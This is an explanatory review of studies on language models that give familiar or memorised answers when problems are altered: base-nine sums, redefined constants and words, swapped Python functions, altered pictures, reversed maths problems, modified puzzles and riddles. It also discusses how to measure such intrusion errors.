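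GPT-4o and o1-mini got perfect scores in 2025 on the puzzles in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*. The puzzles covered bases 4 to 9 and 11 to 19. Each puzzle used unknown symbols as digits and gave the values of some numerals in ordinary decimal notation, and the model had to work out the value of another numeral. Because this task was not addition, the scores do not show whether the models can add reliably in other bases.

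One published puzzle about digit order, from the same set of experiments, gives A B = 51, A C = 57 and D B = 41, and asks for D C. Replacing B with C adds six, so the answer is 47. This reasoning doesn't depend on the base. The puzzles about bases also used four symbols, and if they had the same form, they could be solved with ordinary base-ten subtraction.

GPT-3.5, an older model, solved 14 of the 30 combinations of base and symbol type. It failed both puzzles in base eight but solved both in base nine and both in base eleven, although base eight is more common and so should have been easier. These results are another reason to treat the perfect scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini as weak evidence that either model could carry at nine.

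Liu and colleagues published a more direct test in October 2026. They had eight open models, with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, add and multiply in bases seven and ten. There were 50 problems for each length from one to ten digits. The prompt for base-seven addition stated the rule for carrying, so the models were less likely to miss it than GPT-4 was in 2023.

These models solved every base-ten addition problem but often failed at base-seven multiplication. On average, 40% of the base-seven multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts at each, and in 33 of the 80 combinations of model and length, more than half did. The average unsolved share was below 40% for both base-ten multiplication and base-seven addition.

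The 40% and the perfect record in base-ten addition come from different operations as well as different bases, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the base. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes ten column sums, while multiplying them by the school method takes a hundred single-digit products and then a long addition. One DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters solved 94% of three-digit base-seven multiplications but only 26% of four-digit ones. A model that could multiply only in base ten would already have failed at three digits, so the drop at four digits was probably due to the amount of work.

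Some attempts also ran out of space, because Liu and colleagues limited each answer to 10,240 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attempts at base-seven multiplication used 7,391 tokens on average, compared with 2,702 for base-ten addition. In the condition with the longest attempts, the average equaled the limit, so practically every attempt reached it.

Repeated attempts helped in multiplication as well as in addition. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved 14% of six-digit base-seven multiplication problems on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. Wu and colleagues recorded only one answer per sum, so their figures may similarly understate what GPT-4 could sometimes do.

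### The same rule with unfamiliar digits

A different change leaves the base at ten and replaces the digits. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, swapped each digit for an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7, and asked models to add numbers of up to twenty digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.81% with ordinary digits to 7.51% with symbols, and GPT-4o fell from 93.39% to 9.59%. DeepSeek-V3 did best with symbols, at 16.14%. (The abstract gives 7.5% as the upper limit, which the study's own table contradicts.)

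Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule of addition. Accuracy drops sharply when symbols replace digits, but the symbols also add many steps. To add two ten-digit numbers, a solver who translates the symbols has to convert twenty of them into digits, add ten columns and convert up to eleven digits back. A model that performed each of those 41 steps correctly 94% of the time would get only about 8% of the sums right. A model could therefore score poorly on long sums even if it used a sound method and made only occasional mistakes.

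Results from models trained to reason at length partly support this reading. Yan and colleagues had another model judge whether each solution added its columns correctly. With symbols, Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.77%, while a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning scored 42.94%. But correct columns did not always lead to correct sums. A smaller DeepSeek reasoning model scored 33.41% on columns and only 6.88% on whole answers.

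The symbol test also differs from the base-nine test in that it changes the digits rather than the rule. A model could have a procedure that works in any base and still fail with symbols, because the procedure works only on ordinary digits. There is also usually no familiar answer for the model to give by mistake, since a string of arbitrary symbols has no ordinary sum. The exception is a variant in which Yan and colleagues exchanged digits for other digits, such as 0 for 1. Those problems do have a familiar answer, and accuracy collapsed on them as well.

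### Frontier models on ordinary sums

Even in base ten, the leading models of 2025 were not reliable at adding very long numbers. Bie and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes even at twenty digits.

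Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In some, the model misaligned the two numbers, as if one had shifted by a few places. In others, it carried when a column added up to nine or failed to carry when a column added up to ten. Together these accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three.

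Errors in another base suggest that a model relies on a stored routine only if it is nearly perfect in base ten, and these models are nearly perfect only on fairly short numbers. A test with forty-digit sums in base nine would therefore also need forty-digit sums in base ten. Otherwise, errors from misaligned digits could be mistaken for difficulty with the base.

The models that Bie and colleagues tested and the eight that Liu and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. None of these figures shows how accurately the leading models of late 2026 add in base nine.

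## Counting how many wrong answers are the familiar ones

An investigator has to sort GPT-4's 766 wrong answers in base nine to find out how many were base-ten sums, because accuracy measures only how many answers were right.

### Three ways to count familiar answers

An answer to a discriminating item is correct, familiar, or wrong in some other way. Let *C*, *F* and *O* be the number of answers of each kind. The intrusion rate is the share of wrong answers that are familiar:

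intrusion rate = *F* / (*F* + *O*)

Many studies instead report the share of all answers that are familiar, *F* / (*C* + *F* + *O*). This equals the intrusion rate multiplied by the error rate, so it is low for an accurate model whatever kind of mistakes it makes.

Another measure comes from research on conflicts between a prompt and the facts a model learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different one and then asked the model the question. Their memorisation ratio is *F* / (*F* + *C*), where *F* is the number of responses that give the original answer and *C* is the number that give the replacement. The ratio leaves out all other errors.

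The three measures can rank models differently. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 discriminating items:

| | Correct | Familiar | Other errors | Intrusion rate | Share of all answers | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| Model B | 100 | 450 | 450 | 50% | 45% | 82% |

Model B gives five times as many familiar answers as model A, but they make up only half of its errors, compared with nearly all of model A's. Only the intrusion rate shows this difference.

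The intrusion rate becomes unreliable when a model makes few errors. If a model gets only ten sums wrong and eight of those answers are familiar, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A very accurate model therefore needs a longer or harder test.

### Choosing the sums

Removing the sums that have the same answer in base nine and base ten leaves 3,924 of the 5,184 two-digit base-nine sums, but many of these are still poor test items.

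For example, 28 + 15 is 44 in base nine and 43 in base ten. As with 28 + 35, a solver who worked in base nine but counted one too few in the right-hand column would write 43, the base-ten answer.

An obvious remedy is to choose sums whose two answers lie far apart, but the distance between the numbers can mislead. The sum 62 + 54 is 126 in base nine and 116 in base ten. Those look well separated, yet miscounting the left-hand column by one is enough to turn 126 into 116. What matters is how many separate slips it would take to reach the familiar answer. Counting all 3,924 discriminating sums by this standard gives three groups:

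| How a slip could produce the familiar answer | Example | Correct | Familiar | Share of discriminating sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column miscounted by one | 28 + 15 | 44 | 43 | 47% |
| Both columns miscounted by one | 58 + 67 | 136 | 125 | 26% |
| No such miscount could, because the familiar answer contains a 9 | 27 + 62 | 100 | 89 | 27% |

So on nearly half of the usable sums, a single miscount looks exactly like an intrusion error. If a model counted a column one too low 5% of the time, it would accidentally give the familiar answer to 5% of sums like 28 + 15, but to only 0.25% of sums like 58 + 67, which take two miscounts.

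Sums like 27 + 62 have a different drawback. If the prompt lists the nine permitted digits, a model may compute 89 and then discard it because it contains a 9. Intrusion errors that are common on sums like 58 + 67 but rare on sums like 27 + 62 would suggest that this is happening, so the two groups are worth reporting separately.

An investigator who already has a model's answers to base-nine sums like 28 + 15 can still correct for slips. The correct answer is 44, and the familiar one, 43, is one too low. If slips are as often too high as too low, they should produce about as many 43s as 45s. Suppose that, over many such sums, 90 answers are one too low and 20 are one too high. Slips then probably account for about 20 of the 90, leaving about 70 unexplained. If the counts were 45 and 40, only about 5 would be unexplained. Slips might not be symmetrical, but the model's errors on ordinary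 base-ten sums with carries would show whether it tends to err on the low side.

Multiple-choice tests cause a more serious problem. If the only options are the correct answer and the familiar one, *O* is zero and every error is familiar, so even a program that tossed a coin would have an intrusion rate of 100%. The intrusion rate is meaningless in such a test, but accuracy can still be informative, because guessing alone would not push it far below 50% on a large test. With four options, one of them familiar, guessing would give an intrusion rate of one in three.

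### Redefined symbols and swapped functions

Two-option tests produced the best-known early results. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one question from Redefine, a winning entry, the model was told to redefine π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. Redefine had 1,244 questions about redefined symbols and words, and human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every question they sampled.

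In every series of models tested, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, while the largest scored 50% or less in more than half of the series. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

The small models' better scores don't necessarily mean that they understood the redefinition. The prompt contains the correct answer, 4, as the first digit of 462, but it doesn't contain the familiar answer, 3. A model that tended to repeat parts of its prompt would do well on such a question even if it didn't understand the redefinition.

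In a related entry, Memo Trap, models had to end a quotation with a particular word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". GPT-4 scored below 50% and did worse than every GPT-3 model. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tried the same idea with computer code. Python lets a programmer exchange the names of two built-in functions with a single line:

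```
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, `len` displays text and `print` measures length. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code and put a line like this before each one. This made the original body of the function wrong, so they compared it with a version that had the two names exchanged to match. They calculated which version each model assigned a higher probability.

Every model gave the original version the higher probability every time, so accuracy was zero. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that larger models did worse, meaning that they were more confident in the wrong version. The correlation between model size and this kind of error was 0.94 or higher in three families of text models from Meta and OpenAI, but only 0.46 and 0.10 in Salesforce's code models. Each family had only a few sizes, so even the high correlations are uncertain.

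Comparing probabilities is also a severe test, because code that calls `print` to measure length is so rare that a model could assign it a low probability and still work out what it does. The researchers therefore showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10–18% of the time and OpenAI's less than 4%. Scores so far below the 50% expected from guessing indicate a strong bias towards the familiar version, but they don't measure what share of errors would be familiar if the models wrote the code themselves.

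### Are larger models more prone to familiar answers?

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) redefined fifteen constants from mathematics and physics and tested 19 models. Some prompts set π to 4.5, 500 or −10, and others gave it the value of another constant. The study also redefined units, for example by making a minute 100 seconds long. The questions ranged from the first digit of π to the surface area of the Earth, and models answered both freely and from a list of options.

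The paper's "anchored" answers are intrusion errors, reported as a share of all answers. On the hardest questions, when constants of very different sizes were swapped and models wrote their answers freely, the share rose from 20% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 33% at 70 billion and 53% at 405 billion. Among Mistral's models, it rose from 27% for the smallest to 73% for the largest.

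Each rate evidently comes from only fifteen questions, because every rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth. The rise from 20% to 53% is therefore an increase from three answers to eight.

Another, simpler explanation for the trend is that a model can give the familiar answer to a hard question only if it can solve the familiar version. A small model that can't calculate the Earth's surface area with the ordinary π will be wrong in some other way. Stringli and colleagues found the pattern this would produce. On the hardest questions, the models that did best without any redefinition tended to give familiar answers most often, especially after swaps. On easier questions, the correlation was weak or negative. When asked simple questions about constants with impossible values, such as a π of −10, the three Llama models showed no trend, giving familiar answers 0%, 7% and 0% of the time.

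Some of the hardest questions don't have a clear correct answer. Redefining π as −10 doesn't change the size of the Earth, so a model that gives the usual surface area has arguably answered correctly. The large models' worst results therefore come from the questions where the scoring is most debatable.

One way to allow for differences in ability is to count only the problems that a model can solve in their familiar form. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *CogMath* with mathematics problems that they made unsolvable, either by scrambling the words within each clause or by removing a necessary condition. A model failed if it still gave the original answer. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 all failed more often than two smaller Llama models.

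But the scoring favoured weaker models, because any answer other than the original one counted as a pass. A weak model that was confused by the scrambled words and wrote a random number would pass, while a stronger one that worked out the intended problem and solved it would fail. The researchers suggest that the models "overcorrect" an unsolvable problem into a solvable one. That may be a fault in an examination, but a user who sends a garbled message would often want it.

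The evidence that larger models favor familiar answers more strongly is therefore weaker than the titles of these studies suggest. The best evidence comes from Redefine and the Python test, which have simple questions with clear correct answers, but both offered only two options and tested old models.

The trend doesn't carry over to models that reason for longer, either. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the contest's tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and varied how much written reasoning the models did. On Redefine, Claude improved with longer reasoning, while the two OpenAI models stayed about the same. Most results on the other tasks also held steady or improved. The main exception was Memo Trap, where Claude did worse with extended reasoning than with none, although the two OpenAI models improved.

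### Animals with an extra leg

The highest intrusion rates come from altered pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) tested five models on pictures of dogs with five legs, birds with three, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three, and other familiar things with one detail changed. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On most questions, the models had to count something and could answer with any number.

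The models were right 17.05% of the time and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time, averaged over seven kinds of picture. The familiar answer therefore made up about 91% of the 82.95% of answers that were wrong. One of the seven kinds was optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer is the familiar one. Another was a set of patterned grids that the researchers invented. Without those two, the share is still about 90%.

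These pictures have the same weakness as 28 + 15. A five-legged dog has one leg more than usual, so a model that counts the legs but misses one will answer four. All the models got full marks on the unaltered pictures, but those are not discriminating items in the sense used for base nine. A model can say that a dog has four legs without looking at them, so full marks don't prove that it can count.

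Removing the backgrounds was a better check. Accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%, which lowered the intrusion rate from about 91% to about 57%. Correct answers replaced only about half of the lost familiar answers, and other errors replaced the rest. The backgrounds therefore caused many of the familiar answers, but they also made it harder to see that the models were poor at counting.

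Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that first processes the image, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so information about the extra leg was available to the models. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped very little. Showing them examples, such as pumas with five legs, did not help much either.

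In a separate test, the researchers asked models whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs". The models answered such questions correctly for 25.11% of all altered pictures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answer was always "no" for an altered picture and "yes" for an unaltered one. A model that tended to say "yes" would also do well on the unaltered pictures and badly on the altered ones.

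The patterned grids provide the most useful comparison. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one odd cell. When asked about that cell, the models gave the number that fitted the pattern in 43.45% of all answers and 56.02% of wrong ones. The researchers had made the grids from scratch, so no model could have learned them in training. Models can therefore give the expected answer at a high rate without any stored knowledge of the particular case. As with the animals, though, many of the odd cells differed from the pattern by only one mark, so ordinary miscounts would have produced some of these answers.

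Size and reasoning had mixed effects here too. In two families of open models, larger versions gave familiar answers about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. Among models that reason before answering, familiar answers became steadily less common as reasoning got longer, but accuracy peaked at around 40% and then fell as other errors increased. The fall may be partly because harder pictures lead to longer reasoning.

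These results also differ from those of a base-nine test because the prompt for a base-nine sum includes the changed rule, whereas the model has to detect the dog's fifth leg without being told about it. A familiar answer may therefore mean only that the model missed the change, which is equivalent to ignoring the instruction in a base-nine prompt.

### Reversed mathematics problems

Familiar answers almost disappear when researchers reverse a mathematics problem. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took problems from well-known tests, hid one number in each, supplied the original answer, and asked for the hidden number. If the original problem gave a price and a quantity and asked for the total, the reversed one might give the total and the quantity and ask for the price. The familiar answer is the answer to the original problem, which in this example is the total.

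They tested 20 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The study gives familiar answers as a share of all answers. Dividing by the models' average error rate on the reversed problems gives a rough intrusion rate:

| Source of the problems | Familiar answers, share of all (%) | Approximate intrusion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2021), school arithmetic | 1.4 | 6 |
| MATH-500 (2021), competition problems | 2.9 | 7 |
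| MGSM (2022), school arithmetic in several languages | 1.8 | 5 |
| AIME 2024, competition problems | 1.1 | 1 |
| AIME 2025, competition problems | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| AgentCoMa (2026), arithmetic with common sense | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Even on MATH-500, about 93% of the wrong answers differed from the original answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that errors match the original answer more often on older tests, which models are more likely to have seen in training. They call this evidence of memorisation "suggestive rather than conclusive".

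Part of the difference may be due to chance. Answers in school arithmetic are often small whole numbers, so a wrong answer will sometimes match the original answer by luck. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, which makes accidental matches much rarer.

A model that lost track of the problem could also copy the original answer from the prompt without remembering anything, because the reversed problem contains that answer. *GSM-Symbolic* weakens the case for memorisation further. It changes the numbers in school problems without reversing the problems, and models gave the original answer to 1.8% of them, slightly more than the 1.4% for reversed GSM8K problems.

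The highest rate, 5.7%, came from a cruder version of the reversed GSM8K problems, in which the original question often remained in the prompt beside the new one. A model that answered the original question would produce the original answer, so the rate probably reflects confusing prompts more than memory.

In one published example, a model correctly calculated an answer of −1, then rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative. It went on to write that 100 − |−1| = 20 and gave 20, the original answer, though the subtraction gives 99. A negative length usually means a mistake, which is a plausible reason to doubt −1, but that doesn't explain the 20. The model could have memorized that number or taken it from the prompt.

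### Redefined words

One experiment shows how much a familiar answer can depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one common word as if it were another. They tested all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words. For each pair, they measured the probability the model gave each of the two words as the next word in an unfinished sentence.

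For example, a prompt might redefine "letter" to mean "mouse" and give the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the familiar word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. The memorisation ratio calculated from these probabilities is about 3%.

The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the test. If it used "mouse" in the ordinary way, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to favouring "mouse". The same sentence had little effect without the redefinition. The model could evidently apply the new meaning, since it had just done so. In the terms used for number bases, its return to the familiar answer looks more like a setting that has returned to its usual value than a routine that can only do one thing.

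But the familiar answer may not have been wrong. An instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse" is about how to read a word, and doesn't strictly require the model to write "letter" to refer to a mouse. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this difference between interpreting and producing words. A sentence that uses "mouse" normally may have been good evidence that the word could still refer to mice.

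## Altered puzzles and what models write while solving them

When a model answers a base-nine sum with 89, the answer doesn't show whether the model overlooked the base or read it and then ignored it, but its written reasoning may. Much of the research on this uses famous puzzles instead of sums. Researchers change one condition, often to make the puzzle trivial, and read the model's steps as well as its answer.

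### Rabbits that cannot breed

The Fibonacci rabbit problem starts with one newborn pair of rabbits. A pair is too young to breed at first, but from its third month of life it adds a new pair every month. Each month's total is therefore the previous month's total plus one new pair for every pair that was alive two months ago:

F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2)

This gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 pairs in the twelfth month.

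*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle by making the pair permanently infertile. No rabbits are ever born, so there is one pair in every month. A model that answered without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model wrote out the literal reading, rejected it as "trivial", and treated the infertility as temporary. It then applied the Fibonacci rule and returned to the usual growth sequence.

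The original problem already includes temporary infertility, since young rabbits can't breed yet. The model had therefore replaced the new condition with the most similar old one. Its answer alone would not have shown this, because a model that had missed the word "infertile" entirely would give the same sequence.

### Four collections of altered problems

The rabbits come from a set of 164 items, with 80 altered puzzles based on ten puzzle ideas and 84 altered mathematics competition problems. Jang and colleagues gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and compared versions that reason at length with versions that don't. They describe three patterns in the faulty reasoning, in which a model may try several readings of a plain condition, assume that the question contains an error, or pay attention to only part of the instructions.

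In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, most at primary-school level. In one pair, the question is when two cars will meet. They drive towards each other in the original and away from each other in the altered version. GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong. The study attributes the drop in accuracy on the altered problems to recitation, but its scores don't separate answers that fit the original problem from other errors.

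In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. Four people graded the answers and checked the solutions for material from the original puzzle. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles and tested eleven models.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for models that appear in at least two of the studies. Cells with two figures give accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

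| Model | 158 school-level pairs | 97 trivial puzzles | 149 alterations | 80 altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9 → 21.3 | 75.3 → 19.6 | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no long reasoning | 77.3 → 26.8 | 77.3 → 48.5 | – | 73.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 → 29.9 | 86.7 → 59.8 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 → 22.7 | 87.6 → 59.8 | – | 50.6 |
| o3 | – | 87.6 → 74.2 | 59.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 93.8 → 62.9 | 58.4 | – |

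These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Their scores on altered problems depend heavily on how the researchers chose the problems. Malek and colleagues told the writers of the trivial puzzles to check that large models still failed on them, and to try again if the models succeeded, so o1's 59.8% doesn't estimate how often it would solve a typical altered puzzle.

Malek and colleagues found that o1 got 39 of the 97 trivial puzzles wrong. In 32 of those 39 solutions, the markers found assumptions or steps taken from the original puzzle, and 22 followed the original solution almost exactly. GPT-4o got 78 wrong, with borrowed material in 63 and a near-copy of the original solution in 31. About four-fifths of each model's wrong solutions therefore drew on the original puzzle, but a larger share of o1's were near-copies.

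Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classified individual steps in the models' solutions by whether the premise was correct and whether the conclusion followed from it. In 50 solutions from five small open models, about half of the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third reached a wrong conclusion. The categories don't show whether a step came from the original puzzle, so these counts don't measure the "phantom recall" in the paper's title. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state in the abstract that models do significantly worse than humans on the altered puzzles, but they give no human score, and the human evaluators in the paper marked the models' work.

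### Missing, dismissing and dropping the change

In one of Yan, Xu and colleagues' altered problems, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water drifts downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current, and the solver must work out how long it takes to return. In the original problem, the boat travels downstream under its own power. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the water, so it covers 24 km. It returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, which takes two hours.

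o1 answered twelve hours. It added the two speeds to get 18 km/h, multiplied by eight to get 144 km, and divided by twelve. Neither its answer nor the reasoning that OpenAI displayed mentions drifting, so o1 appears to have missed the change. It made the same mistake when the prompt used "floating" instead, but it noticed the change when the prompt used both words. A slightly stronger cue was evidently enough, which suggests that o1 could already solve the altered problem.

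One puzzle in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' collection alters a problem about three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4, since they avoid a collision only if all three go the same way. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. One model explicitly set the change aside, writing that it was interpreting this phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and answered 3/4. But picking one fixed direction "randomly" makes little sense, and many human readers would also suspect a mistake.

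A model can also apply the change and then ignore it. Malek and colleagues altered a puzzle in which four people and their supplies must cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. They raised the limit to 300 kg so everyone could cross at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, got 290 kg, and wrote that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and planned five crossings.

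The original puzzle takes nine crossings, so Claude's answer of five is not an intrusion error as defined for base-nine sums. But the plan of ferrying people back and forth clearly comes from puzzles of this type, and counting familiar answers would have missed this influence.

Models can also borrow steps from the original puzzle and still answer correctly. Another original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same. They can't, because the three numbers always leave different remainders when divided by three. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is an obvious yes, since the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 answered yes, but only after working through the remainders and finding that they did not rule it out, which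 doesn't prove that it can happen.

Jang and colleagues tried to measure how often models recognize a change and still fail. They had GPT-4o mini compare the first fifteen paragraphs of each attempt with the correct solution, and counted the condition as understood if any part was similar. On the altered puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B passed this test in 84% of attempts with long reasoning off and 96% with it on, but it answered correctly in 68% with long reasoning off and 37% with it on. Most of its errors with long reasoning therefore came after it had written something similar to the correct solution. The test is lenient, though, and a model could pass it without settling on the new condition.

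Long reasoning did not have this effect on every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 73% to 53%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at 66%. On Yan, Xu and colleagues' altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with or without long reasoning.

### How far to trust the written steps

A model's written steps may leave out whatever determined its answer. Claude's remark about the 300 kg limit is not a sensible reason for several crossings, but it would be understandable if the model had already chosen a plan with several crossings and then written a sentence to justify it. The reasoning of o1 is even harder to examine because OpenAI displays only a summary of it.

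*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that starting a model's reasoning with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could greatly change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. The written text therefore helps determine the answer. The study also found that a model's choice of strategy correlated more with irrelevant features of a question's wording than with the problem's structure. A model is unlikely to mention such features in its steps, so a reader could follow every step and still not know why the model chose that method.

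Cutting the reasoning short tests more directly whether later steps change the answer. Jang and colleagues forced Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on altered problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and from 31% to 42% on altered problems from the MATH-500 test. Further reasoning seems to have often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On the original AIME problems, which need more work, the same limit reduced accuracy from 73% to 29%.

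Three of the six altered mathematics problems that the paper prints have faulty answers. One asks when (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2, and the official answer is 3 or −1. Only 3 is correct, because the denominator is zero at −1. A careful solver would therefore lose the mark that a hasty one would get. Another problem uses each digit from 1 to 9 once and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/ghi when a to f are consecutive numbers. The official answer is 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84. The third asks for the least value of a sum that has none, because the sum can get ever closer to its limit without reaching it.

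If faults like these are common in the full set, they could explain part of the advantage of short reasoning. They don't affect the puzzles, where Qwen3-32B's loss from long reasoning was larger.

### Do models take the change for a mistake?

One of the rival explanations for a base-ten answer to a base-nine sum was that the model suspects the user made a mistake. Written reasoning sometimes supports this directly. Jang and colleagues added a statement to one puzzle saying it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model took the statement for a typing error.

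To test the explanation more widely, Yan, Xu and colleagues assured the model before each problem that the problem was correct and told it to follow the literal meaning. If most errors came from models treating the alterations as mistakes, and the assurance stopped this, accuracy on the altered problems should have risen close to its level on the originals.

| Model | Altered, no assurance | Altered, with assurance | Original, no assurance | Original, with assurance |
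|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 80.9 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 20.9 | 31.9 | 81.9 | 44.4 |

The assurance raised accuracy on the altered problems by about five points across all the models, closing roughly a tenth of the gap. For o1, it closed about a fifth.

It lowered accuracy on the original problems by about three points on average. The drop was small for most models, and Gemini 2.0 Pro alone accounted for about half of the average. Gemini had begun to interpret problems too literally. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that the problem had no answer because "fair" was not defined.

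Some of the drop in accuracy may come from adding any instruction at all. *TopoBench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 40% of a set of hard spatial puzzles with a plain prompt, but only 24–30% when the prompt also included a sentence of advice on strategy. The set had only 50 puzzles, so the difference is five to eight puzzles.

Jang and colleagues tried three similar assurances on Qwen3-32B, but only with altered mathematics problems. The most effective one raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the altered AIME problems and from 31% to 41% on the altered MATH-500 problems, without reducing accuracy on the originals.

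These results suggest that models' suspicion of mistakes in the puzzles explains some of their wrong answers, but not most. The test's weakness is that a model which dismissed a plain statement about the Tower of Hanoi as a typing error could also dismiss the guarantee that the puzzle contains no errors.

Yan, Xu and colleagues also ran a version that is less open to this objection. They showed the model the original problem with its solution as an example, then the altered problem, and included the assurance. Seeing both versions gave the model more reason to treat the difference as deliberate. o1's accuracy rose to 49%, still far below its 86% on the originals. o1 also seems not to have suspected a mistake in the boat problem, because nothing in its displayed reasoning questions the wording.

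### One famous solution or a routine for a whole class

A model that answers an altered puzzle with the original solution may be recalling that one solution, not running a stored routine. A model can answer a riddle that thousands of websites explain without a routine, so recall in riddles is weak evidence about how a model adds numbers.

The best evidence of recall comes from *The Riddle Riddle*, in which Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and altered versions without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed.

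The nine models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops and Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. This share is high partly because the altered riddles are so easy that a model that reads them literally is rarely wrong.

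Fascendini and colleagues tested recall by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43, where 1 would mean no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). A general habit of looking for tricks would not by itself explain why models did worse on altered versions of riddles they remembered better. But the effect on the altered riddles is modest, so such a habit could still cause many of the errors.

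None of the nine models used extended reasoning in this test, so the results don't show how they would do on altered riddles if they reasoned first. They gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation, which leaves much less to examine than the long solutions from 2025.

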